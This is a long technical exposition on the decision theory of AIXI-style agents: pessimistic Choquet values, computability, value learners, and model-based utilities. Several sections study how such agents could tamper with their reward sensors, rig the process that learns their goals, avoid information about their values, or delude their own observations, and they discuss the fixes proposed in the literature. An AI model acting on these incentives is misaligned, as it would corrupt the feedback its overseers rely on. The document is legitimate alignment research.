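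The minimum also ranges over the agent's own later actions. Suppose a history is worth 1, minus 2⁻ᵗ for each day t on which the agent presses a forbidden button. The agent's policy is never to press it, and a probability of 0.2 is missing at the start. The worst continuation, in which the agent presses the button every day, is worth 0, so the policy is worth only 0.8. Taking the minimum over percepts alone would avoid this, since the policy already determines the agent's actions.

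### The perilous environment

The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. Suppose that in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise the agent never receives another percept. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the reward on day t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 under either interpretation, because no probability is missing. If it always takes the risk, it receives its reward on day t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Under the death interpretation, this policy is worth

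Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ × 2 = 2/3,

so the agent should play safe.

Under the imprecise interpretation, the agent still gets a reward of at least 1 on every day after the predictions stop. It is guaranteed a total of 1, and each reward of 2 adds another 2⁻ᵗ to this. The value of the risky policy is

1 + Σₜ 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ = 4/3,

and the agent should take the risk. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral exceeds the usual value here because 0 is not a possible reward. The calculation shows that the difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. The pessimistic agent is the bolder one, because the worst reward it can imagine is better than no reward.

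The results also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Subtracting the same number from both rewards makes no difference to an agent with ordinary beliefs, but it matters under the death interpretation.

| Possible rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy, death interpretation | Risky policy, imprecise interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

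The death interpretation effectively gives a reward of 0 on each day after the history ends. When all rewards are negative, ending the history is therefore better than continuing it, and the agent takes the risk partly because the history might end. Under the imprecise interpretation, the risky policy is better by 1/3 in every row.

However, the imprecise interpretation depends on which rewards count as possible. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards 1 and 2, the risky policy's value falls from 4/3 to 2/3, and the safe policy becomes better. This happens even if none of the agent's hypotheses ever predicts a reward of 0.

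### Approximating values from below

The imprecise interpretation has an advantage in the third test of admissibility, which is whether an algorithm can approximate the values of policies. Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 16 covers utility functions that are non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. For these functions, a policy's Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the probabilities of histories under that policy are. The highest Choquet value that any policy can reach is also lower semicomputable if the environment is.

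To see why, we can rewrite the Choquet value in terms of the guaranteed utility g. Let x⁻ be the history x without its last step. Then

V = g(start) + Σₓ ν(x) [g(x) − g(x⁻)],

where the sum runs over all finite histories x of at least one step. In the perilous environment, the guaranteed utility at the start is 1, and each reward of 2 on day t raises it by 2⁻ᵗ, which gives 4/3 as before.

The guaranteed utility never falls as a history gets longer, because each new step only removes some of the possible continuations. All the terms in the sum are therefore non-negative. If an algorithm replaces each probability ν(x) with an estimate that is too low, the total is also too low and rises towards V as the estimates improve. The algorithm can approximate g from below as well. If every continuation of x is worth more than some number q, then by Kőnig's lemma the algorithm can confirm this for all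 of them at some finite depth.

Under the death interpretation, this argument fails when rewards can be negative, because the change from x⁻ to x is the latest discounted reward. When that reward is negative, raising the estimate of ν(x) lowers the total, so the estimates of the value can go down as well as up.

For example, a hypothesis could run some program and, if it halts, give a reward of −1 on day 1 and 0 on every later day. If the program never halts, no percept arrives. With weights of 2⁻ᵗ, every policy's value under the death interpretation is −1/2 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an algorithm could approximate this value from below for any program. Its estimates would eventually rise above −1/2 if and only if the program never halts. By running the program and the approximation side by side, we could then determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm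 can do.

The imprecise interpretation avoids this difficulty. If the possible rewards are 0 and −1, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 every day, for a total of −1. An algorithm can guess −1 at first and raise its guess to −1/2 if the program halts. The utility is negative here, but adding 1 makes it non-negative and raises every Choquet value by 1, so the theorem still applies.

The same problem affects other utilities for ended histories. The probability that a history ends at x is ν(x) minus the total probability of its continuations. An algorithm can approximate both terms from below, but generally not their difference. Even computable utilities for ended histories can therefore lead to values that are not lower semicomputable.

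#### What continuity adds

Theorem 16 does not cover the earlier waiting problem, in which pressing a button for the first time on day t is worth 1 − 1/t, because that utility function is lower semicomputable but not continuous.

Much of the theorem would hold without continuity. The formula for V only requires that the guaranteed utility rises to the true utility along every infinite history, which is true of every lower semicomputable function. If a policy's value is greater than some number q, finitely many terms of the sum already add up to more than q, and those terms depend only on what the policy does in finitely many steps. An algorithm can therefore go through all policies that follow a finite table and then repeat a default action, and keep the highest value found so far. This value rises to the least upper bound on the values of all policies, so the bound is still lower semicomputable,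 but it may not be a maximum. In the waiting problem, the algorithm's successive values might be 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on, and the least upper bound is 1, which no policy reaches.

#### From values to actions

An algorithm that approximates values from below still can't always tell which of two actions is better. If its current estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, the second estimate may overtake the first at any later time. Leike and Hutter's procedure for finding nearly best policies only needs values to be limit computable, and Wyeth and Hutter say their theorem doesn't directly improve that result. The theorem may help with AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. AIXItl needs lower bounds because it relies on programs that provably do not overstate the value they can achieve. Whether it converges to AIXI also depends on the strength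 of its proof system.

Bayesian updating causes another difficulty. To update on a history x, the agent divides the probability of each continuation by ν(x). Even when an algorithm can approximate both numbers from below, their quotient is often not lower semicomputable, because raising the estimate of ν(x) lowers the quotient. Wyeth and Hutter skip the division. Once x has happened, the agent treats its past actions as fixed and compares the unnormalised values of its remaining options. This leaves the ranking unchanged, because the division would scale every value by the same positive number.

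### Is pessimism justified?

Computability alone is a weak reason for an agent to assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the imprecise interpretation does not by itself justify pessimism, and Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for it. If nothing is known about how the missing probability divides among the continuations, it is unclear why an agent should act as if all of it went to the worst one. In the lamp example, the agent would use a value of 1.8 even though the range extends to 2.2.

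Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which a person can't attach probabilities. The essay *Knightian uncertainty* rejects maximising minimum expected utility in general. An advocate of that rule, whom the essay calls Sir Percy, claimed that Bayesian reasoning can't capture his preferences. The essay replies that an ordinary maximiser of expected utility can act in line with them. If that is right, cautious behaviour is not evidence for a separate decision rule.

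Vanessa Kosoy defends pessimism as part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. A common objection is that such an agent would be paralysed by remote dangers. Since anyone could have a stroke in the next few seconds, it seems the agent should plan for one. Kosoy answers that the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. It takes the minimum expected utility within each hypothesis, but it has a prior over many hypotheses. One of them may put an upper bound on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn from experience that this hypothesis is a good one.

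AIXI's beliefs have a similar structure, since the worst case assumed for each silent program counts only in proportion to that program's weight. The similarity is limited because a silent program puts no bounds on what happens next, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can rule out some distributions and leave others open.

Kosoy also argues that agents with limited computing power need hypotheses of this kind. People often defend Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI's beliefs, by saying that the universe is simple. For an agent with limited computing power, the universe would also have to be easy to compute, which Kosoy considers false. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that the agent can exploit, and it can leave the rest open.

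This defence explains why a realistic agent might use imprecise beliefs, but it gives less support for using the minimum rather than another rule, such as the Hurwicz rule. The Hurwicz rule averages the worst and best cases, with weight t on the worst and 1 − t on the best. In the lamp example with t = 1/2, it gives (1.8 + 2.2)/2 = 2. Kosoy shows that an agent that applies the minimum to a different set of distributions can make the same choice as a Hurwicz agent. The method finds the distribution in the original set that is best for the Hurwicz agent's preferred action, then mixes every distribution in the set with it, giving weight t to the original distribution and 1 − t to the best one. Over the new set, the preferred action's worst case equals its Hurwicz score, and every other action's worst case is at most its own Hurwicz score, so the preferred action also has the best worst case.

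If the utility function has a short description and t is not too small, the new beliefs still favour simple hypotheses in much the same way. One reply to Kosoy was that this shows that beliefs which favour simplicity lead to Hurwicz-like behaviour, but doesn't make the minimum fundamental. Kosoy agreed that the argument doesn't justify the Hurwicz rule and said it only helps someone who already accepts the rule.

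Wyeth makes a related point about AIXI. Suppose an algorithm can find the next percept that leads to the lowest guaranteed utility, whatever the agent does. Then for any history x with a short description, a short program behaves as expected up to x and produces the worst available percepts from then on. AIXI already gives this program considerable weight, even without the Choquet integral. But if an algorithm can find the best percepts, an equally short program produces those, so the argument supports giving extra weight to both extremes, as the Hurwicz rule does.

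A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposed a more practical argument. AIXI improves its situation by steering events, which it can't do when it can't predict them. The results in those cases will be about average, and much worse than what AIXI could achieve elsewhere. That is a reason to expect mediocre results from the missing probability, but not the worst ones.

How much pessimism affects behaviour depends on whether the agent's actions make a difference in the worst case. If a meteor would make all actions equally bad, that possibility adds the same amount to the value of every action and does not affect the agent's choice. If some actions would still have value, an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor may spend much of its time on those, such as saying goodbye.

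### Removing the gap

Solomonoff proposed normalisation, which divides the missing probability among the possible next symbols in proportion to the probabilities they already have. In the lamp example, the two readings have probability 0.4 each, so each gets half of the missing 0.2 and rises to 0.5. The expected utility is then 2. Normalisation produces an ordinary probability distribution, so the utility function no longer has to cover histories that end.

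Normalisation has one clear advantage for prediction. Suppose every second symbol of a sequence repeats the one before it, and an adversary chooses the rest. The normalised mixture can learn to predict the symbols that follow such a rule, but the unnormalised mixture may not. Wyeth suggests that this result makes sense if the missing probability is unallocated. A predictor that assigns some probability to the sequence ending loses accuracy when the sequence continues.

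But normalisation removes the danger from the perilous environment. The risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and the hypothesis assigns the other 1/2 to no outcome. Normalisation raises the reward's probability to 1, so always taking the risk is worth 2. This value is wrong if the missing probability stood for the agent's destruction, but reasonable if the hypothesis just made no prediction about what happens next.

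The result also depends on when the agent normalises. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. One predicts a lit lamp with certainty. The other gives 0.2 to a dark lamp and leaves the other 0.8 unassigned. Together they give 0.5 to lit and 0.1 to dark, and normalising the mixture raises these to about 0.83 and 0.17. If the agent normalises each hypothesis before mixing them, lit and dark each get 0.5. Wyeth considers the second method perhaps more natural, provided the agent applies it only to hypotheses that still make some prediction. Neither method keeps the probabilities lower semicomputable in general, because both divide by a sum that an algorithm can only approximate.

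*An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (Wyeth, 2026) avoids the gap by building a mixture of only ordinary distributions. No algorithm can list exactly the programs that define such distributions, so Wyeth repairs the programs that don't. The procedure runs each program to estimate the probabilities of more and more finite sequences, with increasing precision. As long as the estimates are consistent, it adds them as constraints on a distribution. If the program produces inconsistent estimates or fails to produce one, the procedure stops adding constraints and picks a fixed distribution that satisfies the existing ones.

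A program that computes a distribution keeps it unchanged. Any other program provides only finitely many constraints, which also lead to a computable distribution. Nobody can tell which case applies while a program is still running, so the resulting mixture is only limit computable. Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that no mixture of all computable distributions could be limit computable. Wyeth's proof has not been peer reviewed.

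Wyeth argues that losing lower semicomputability may not matter much. To learn and predict, an agent needs the probability of the next symbol given the history, and that probability is only limit computable under the usual universal mixture too. In the long run, both mixtures predict nearly as well as any computable predictor.

The proof is about predicting sequences, but Wyeth suggests that the mixture could also be a basis for AIXI. The agent would then need utilities only for infinite histories, and the death and imprecise interpretations would give the same values. But it would lose Theorem 16's guarantee that an algorithm can approximate values from below. If the utility function and the policy are computable, the policy's value would still be limit computable. For any margin of error, the history up to some fixed time determines the utility to within that margin, so an algorithm only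 has to estimate the probabilities of finitely many histories at a time.

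## Agents that average over candidate utility functions

Designers who don't know which utility function to give an agent can supply several candidates and let the agent work out which is correct. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls such agents value learners. They can learn and maximise an unknown utility function, provided their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. The agent starts with a weight for each candidate and has a rule that gives the weights after any history h. The utility of h is the average of the candidates under those weights:

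u(h) = Σᵢ P(Uᵢ | h) Uᵢ(h).

Suppose an agent makes a drink for Ann, who wants either tea or coffee. The candidate utility function *Tea* is 1 if she gets tea and 0 otherwise, and *Coffee* is the reverse. Both start with weight 0.5. The agent can ask Ann, who is absent-minded and names the drink she wants with probability 0.8. If she says "tea", the weight of *Tea* rises to 0.8, so the expected utility is 0.8 for making tea and 0.2 for making coffee. An agent that asks and follows the answer has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an agent that doesn't ask.

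The forum post *value learners and wireheading* explains Dewey's rule, under which the agent judges each possible future by the weights it would give the candidate utility functions in that future. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what happens if the agent uses its present weights instead. A hypothetical agent thinks it equally likely that cakes or deaths are good, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask first which is good, and it will accept the answer. Under its present weights, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking would lead to either outcome with equal probability, for an average of 1, so the agent prefers to cause three deaths without asking. Under Dewey's rule, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

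An average also depends on the scale of each candidate. Multiplying Coffee by 10 doesn't change what an agent with only that utility function would do. But a value learner would then make coffee unless the weight of Tea was above 10/11. The evidence about Ann's preference doesn't determine this scale, so the designers have to choose it.

An average of candidate utility functions may fall outside an admissible class even if every candidate belongs to it. Hibbard and Mennen proposed utility functions that depend on the agent's model of its environment, and these raise a similar problem.

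### Finite histories

Averaging is harmless if all histories have the same finite length, one algorithm can compute every candidate and its weight, and no candidate's absolute value exceeds a common bound B. With finitely many candidates, the algorithm only has to multiply and add. With infinitely many, it can go down the list until the weights total more than 1 − ε, which always happens because all the weights sum to 1. Leaving out the remaining candidates changes the average by less than εB. The composite utility is therefore computable and has the same bound. A best policy exists because, with finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

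Without a common bound on the candidate utility functions, their weighted average can be infinite even if each one is bounded. For each i ≥ 1, suppose the i-th candidate has weight 2⁻ⁱ and assigns utility 4ⁱ if a lamp lights and 0 otherwise. If the lamp lights, the weighted average is the sum of 2ⁱ over all i, which is infinite.

The weights usually come from Bayes' rule,

P(Uᵢ | h) = wᵢ νᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(h),

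where wᵢ is the starting weight of Uᵢ, and νᵢ(h) is the probability of the percepts in h, given the actions in h, if Uᵢ is correct. If an algorithm can compute all the numbers on the right and the denominator is positive, it can compute the weights. The agent needs a separate rule for histories to which it gave probability zero. An algorithm may be unable to tell when that rule applies, since no finite number of approximations can show that a number is exactly zero.

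### Weights from a universal mixture

An agent with AIXI's beliefs cannot compute these probabilities. It can only approximate two numbers from below: P(U₁, h), the joint probability that U₁ is correct and h happens, and P(h), the total probability of h. The weight of U₁ is P(U₁, h) / P(h), and the estimate of this ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of the two numbers rise.

For example, an algorithm might first establish that P(U₁, h) is at least 0.02 and P(h) is at least 0.05, which gives an estimated weight of 0.4. If it then finds another program that produces h under a different candidate, the lower bound on P(h) might rise to 0.08, and the estimate would fall to 0.25. Later discoveries might raise the two bounds to 0.06 and 0.12, and the estimate would rise to 0.5.

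Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that conditional probabilities under a universal mixture are limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that these probabilities are neither lower nor upper semicomputable. Upper semicomputability fails even for the empty history, where the conditional probability equals the mixture's ordinary probability. An algorithm can approximate that probability from below. The mixture is not computable, as it would be if an algorithm could also approximate the probability from above.

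The proof that the mixture's predictions are not lower semicomputable comes from Sterkenburg. Suppose an algorithm could approximate from below the probability that the lamp is lit tomorrow, given any record. We could then light the lamp every day until the algorithm confirms that this probability is at least 1/2, leave the lamp dark the next day, and repeat. The confirmation always comes, because the mixture's probability that the lamp is lit approaches 1 if the lamp keeps being lit. The resulting sequence is computable, so the mixture's predictions of it must become almost perfect. But the mixture gives darkness a probability of at most 1/2 on each of the infinitely many dark days, which is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

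A composite utility function can be impossible for any algorithm to approximate from below or from above, even if the candidates are constants. Suppose an agent runs for n days, and the lamp on day n + 1 will show which of two candidates is correct. U₁ is 1 on every history and is correct if the lamp is lit. U₂ is 0 on every history and is correct otherwise. The composite utility of an n-day history is then the probability, given that history, that the lamp will be lit on day n + 1. No algorithm can approximate these utilities from below for every n, and none can do it from above.

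If finitely many candidate utility functions and their weights are limit computable, so is their weighted average. This follows from Leike and Hutter's proof that sums, products and quotients of limit computable functions are limit computable, as long as no denominator is zero. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, provide another class of functions closed under this averaging.

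### Infinite histories

On infinite histories, averaging can make a utility function discontinuous even if all the probabilities are computable. The earlier example with a warning light has a discontinuity where the light never flashes. With noisier evidence, the discontinuities can be everywhere.

Suppose an agent receives one bit a day. Each bit is 1 with probability 1/3 if U₁ is correct and with probability 2/3 if U₂ is correct. If both candidates start with equal weight, each 0 doubles the odds in favour of U₁ and each 1 halves them. After n bits with k ones, the odds are

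2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻²ᵏ to 1.

Ten bits with three ones give odds of 16 to 1, so U₁ has a weight of about 0.94.

As n grows, the weight of U₁ approaches 1 if the long-run share of ones is below 1/2 and 0 if the share is above 1/2. No finite record determines this share, because any number of zeros could be followed by only ones. If the agent uses the limiting weights, the composite utility is therefore discontinuous at every history where U₁ and U₂ disagree, even if U₁ and U₂ are both smooth.

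On the history 010101…, the odds alternate between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the weights have no limit. The designers can assign utilities to such histories separately, but this cannot make the composite limit computable in general. Suppose U₁ is always 1 and U₂ is always 0. Alternating runs of zeros and ones, each long enough to move an algorithm's guess, would keep the guesses from converging, as with the goal of lighting a lamp on infinitely many days.

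A composite utility can also be continuous but not computable. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) construct two computable random quantities between 0 and 1 for which the conditional distribution of the first, given the second, encodes the halting problem, so anyone who could compute that distribution could determine which programs eventually stop. *Conditional probabilities and van Lambalgen theorem revisited* (2016) gives a simpler example, based on an increasing computable sequence of fractions whose limit is not computable.

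We can adapt that example to utility functions. As before, let U₁ always be 1 and U₂ always be 0. If the lamp first lights on day n, let U₁ be correct with probability aₙ. Every probability the agent needs on any given day is computable. But if the lamp never lights, the weight of U₁ rises towards α, so the utility of that history is α.

Ackerman and colleagues also show that conditional distributions become computable if the measurements contain independent, computable noise with a sufficiently smooth and bounded density. This covers many ordinary measurements, such as a thermometer reading with a small random error. The result does not help with an endless stream of bits. If the probabilities of a 1 were 0.49 and 0.51, the weights would change more slowly, but their limits would be the same.

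### Cancelling the denominator

An agent needs the expected value of its utility function to choose a policy, and this can be easier to approximate than the function itself. To calculate the value of a policy π at the start, the agent multiplies the utility of each history by P(h). This cancels the denominator of the weights:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h) Σᵢ [P(Uᵢ, h) / P(h)] Uᵢ(h) = Σₕ Σᵢ P(Uᵢ, h) Uᵢ(h).

All the probabilities here assume that the agent follows π. In the drink example, the joint probability that Ann wants tea and says "tea" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the joint probability that she wants coffee and says "coffee" is also 0.4. Following her answer is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, as before, but without using posterior weights.

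*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses this cancellation to stop a single-action agent from tampering with its evidence. The consequences for computability below are derived from the definitions and are not a published theorem.

Suppose the candidates are non-negative, and one algorithm can approximate all of them and all the joint probabilities from below. For finite histories, V(π) is then a sum of products of non-negative numbers that the algorithm approximates from below, so V(π) is lower semicomputable. In the earlier example, the estimated weight of U₁ fell from 0.4 to 0.25, but the estimate of P(U₁, h) stayed at 0.02, so the estimated contribution to the value, 0.02 × U₁(h), did not fall. The agent can therefore approximate values, but not the composite utility, from below.

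For infinite histories, the formula becomes

V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π),

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected value of Uᵢ under π if Uᵢ is correct. If the hypotheses can stop predicting, Wyeth and Hutter's theorem on Choquet values applies to each candidate that is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. The weighted sum of these values is lower semicomputable too.

A best policy can exist even when the composite utility is discontinuous. Suppose the beliefs are ordinary probabilities and the candidates are continuous with a common bound. If two policies agree for long enough, they give nearly the same expected utility under every candidate, except for some whose total weight is tiny. Their overall values are therefore close, and the compactness argument for continuous utility functions then shows that a best policy exists. This applies to the stream of bits, where the composite may be discontinuous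 at every history.

If each candidate is a discounted sum of bounded daily scores, the agent can score each day with that day's weights instead of the limiting weights, as in the warning-light example. Every policy keeps the same value, because a candidate's expected future weight equals its present weight. For example, if one bit changes a weight of 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, the average is still 1/2. If the daily scores and weights are computable, this replaces a discontinuous utility function with a computable one that ranks all policies the same way.

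### Predictions and weights that disagree

The denominator only cancels if the agent's predictions and its weights come from the same joint prior. Suppose the agent predicts histories with one distribution, B, and learns its utility function with another, C. A history then contributes

B(h) × [C(Uᵢ, h) / C(h)] × Uᵢ(h).

A higher estimate of C(h) lowers this number, so the argument for approximating values from below no longer works. The agent may also have a reason to tamper with its evidence.

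Everitt and Hutter's agent learns its utility function from rewards. A person observes the state of the world, s, and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility. If the agent receives reward r, it keeps only the candidate utility functions u for which u(s) = r, so their average in that state is r. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further restrictions, this agent values each action as a reward-maximising agent would. If it could make its sensor always report the highest reward, it would do so and conclude that it had reached an excellent state.

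For example, suppose the agent plays chess, the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and it initially considers all three equally likely for every position. If it makes its sensor always report 1, B assigns a probability close to 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3. The agent then counts the position as a win and values the tampering at about 1, although the position would be worth (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0 under the starting weights.

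Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions for which B and C give the same probabilities of rewards in every state that might result. The denominator then cancels, and the value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵤ C(u) u(s).

The reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it. The designers don't have to specify which actions count as tampering, but they need a prior over utility functions that fits the agent's predictions whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify such a prior reliably.

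### Evidence that the agent can control

The agent's actions must also not affect which candidate is correct. Armstrong considers a version of the cake example in which the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake", but its weights stay at 0.5 until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. This could not happen under a single joint prior, because if the answer is evidence and the agent knows what it will be, the weights should already have changed.

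Armstrong proposes "conservation of expected ethics", a rule under which no action may change the expected weight of any candidate. This rule is not strict enough to stop an agent from avoiding information about its values. Suppose an agent gives cake and death a weight of 0.5 each. It can produce three of one but only one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. Without further information about its values, it would produce three of the easier one, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it learned that the harder one is good, it would expect only 1, so it would avoid learning this. The rule permits this because the expected weights of cake and death are 0.5 either way. Armstrong therefore requires the expected weights to stay the same given any fact, such as "cake is the harder one", but acknowledges that this condition may be too strong to be useful.

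*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two related conditions on learning processes. Its reward functions are utility functions, since they assign a number to each complete history. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function is a fact about the environment and the agent learns about it by Bayes' rule. Meeting this condition guarantees the joint prior needed for the cancellation. A process is unriggable if no policy can change the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

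In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker goal gives a reward of 10 and the doctor goal a reward of 1. The type of process depends on what the child believes the parents would say.

| Beliefs about the parents | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Uninfluenceable |
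| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Banker or doctor, 1/2 each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the second case, the parents might disagree. The correct goal would then depend on which parent the child asks, so the parent's answer can't be evidence about a fact that was settled before the child asked.

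In the third case, the child chooses its own goal. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either goal. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father gives more reward under both goals, 10 instead of 9 under the banker goal and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents with an unriggable process never choose an option that is worse than another under every goal. If a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to choose such an option.

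An agent can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has probability 1/2, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal. Armstrong's stricter condition excludes this, because the reversal changes the goal for either result of the flip.

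Any unriggable process has the same values as some uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments and different reward functions. In the second case in the table, if both parents would say banker, the new reward function is 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function. The cancellation works for these new functions, but subtracting a term turns its approximation from below into one from above, so the values may no longer be lower semicomputable.

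#### Experiments and a counterfactual fix

Armstrong and colleagues tested the banker and doctor example on a small grid with a standard reinforcement learning method. The agent can walk to the money, worth 10 under the banker goal, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor goal. Each step costs 0.1. The agent can visit a parent first, and each goal has weight 1/2 until it does. They compared this agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, and took the mother's answer as correct.

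| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its value by its own rule | Its value by the mother's answer | Value for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
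| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, the agent can predict both parents' answers. It still goes to the mother unnecessarily when her answer would raise its reward, and it avoids both parents when their answers would lower it. In the third row, it always asks the father, because he is closer and either parent's answer would settle its goal. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, the agent pursues the wrong goal.

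The second agent illustrates a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

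This method requires the designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues expect that the learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

Armstrong's 2015 paper takes a different approach that allows later changes. When a signal tells an agent to switch from utility function u to utility function v, the agent adopts

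v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

For example, if the agent expects 10 from keeping u and 2 from v after the switch, it adds 8 to v. It then expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. The method requires both expectations to be finite. Because it subtracts one of them, the new function may not be lower semicomputable even if u and v are. Before the switch, the agent cares only about u and would give up any amount of v for a slight gain in u.

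## Utilities that depend on the agent's own model or beliefs

A value learner is uncertain about which utility function is correct. Another agent may know exactly what it values but be uncertain whether the world contains it. Its utility function then needs an input the agent infers, such as a model of the world or a probability. Researchers have proposed such functions mainly to stop agents from deceiving their own sensors and to make agents explore.

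### Utility on a single best model

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau study a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They argue that the box undermines agents that maximise rewards, pursue a goal defined by observations, or try to predict their next observation. Suppose a reward-maximising agent is 90% sure that the box exists and would give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Doing its task without the box gives 0.8 per step if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The expected reward per step is then at least 0.9 for using the box and at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 for doing the task.

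Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead. The agent first finds the single most probable program given the history h:

q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q).

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is the program's prior weight, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then averages over the sequences z of internal states that the program may have gone through:

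u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_{q₀}(h, z).

The designers don't know in advance which model the agent will learn, so they supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm that looks for a matching part of the model. If nothing matches, the agent has no usable goal.

One of Hibbard's two examples has a switch that moves to a random position every fourth step and stays there for the next three. The agent guesses the switch's next position and gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right. A sensor shows the position, but the agent can make the sensor show anything. If the utility depended on the sensor, the agent could make the sensor match each guess and get 1 every time.

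Hibbard's agent first learns a model during a long training period. It can tell the switch from the sensor because the sensor returns to its earlier reading when the agent stops overriding it. After training, the agent's utility depends on the switch in its model. If the agent watches the sensor, it is right at three of every four steps and half the time at the fourth, for an average utility of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overrides the sensor, its average utility is 0.5, so it has a reason not to override the sensor all the time.

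This protects the agent's information rather than the sensor itself. The agent needs only one accurate reading after each random move, so it loses nothing by overriding the sensor at the other three steps. Hibbard also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment gains nothing from further observations. The paper supports its proposal with examples but does not prove that a broad class of agents avoids delusion.

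#### What happens when the ranking changes

If an agent computes utility from only its most probable model, the utility can jump when another model becomes more probable. Suppose that a lamp lights each day with probability 2/3 under model A and 1/3 under model B, and that both models have the same prior weight. The world is worth 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true. After the lamp has lit on 51 of 101 days, A is twice as probable as B, so the utility is 1. After two more days without light, B is twice as probable as A, so the utility is 0. An average weighted by the models' probabilities would have fallen only from 0.67 to 0.33.

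If an agent computes utility from its best model alone, the utility can jump when the best model changes, and this can give the agent a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose model A has weight 0.6 and gives a utility of 1, model B has weight 0.4 and gives a utility of 0, and the agent can run a test that settles which is true. Without the test, A remains the best model and the utility is 1. If the agent predicts the test's result using both models, its expected utility from running the test is only 0.6, so it avoids the test. If the agent instead averaged utility over the models by weight, its expected utility would be 0.6 with or without the test.

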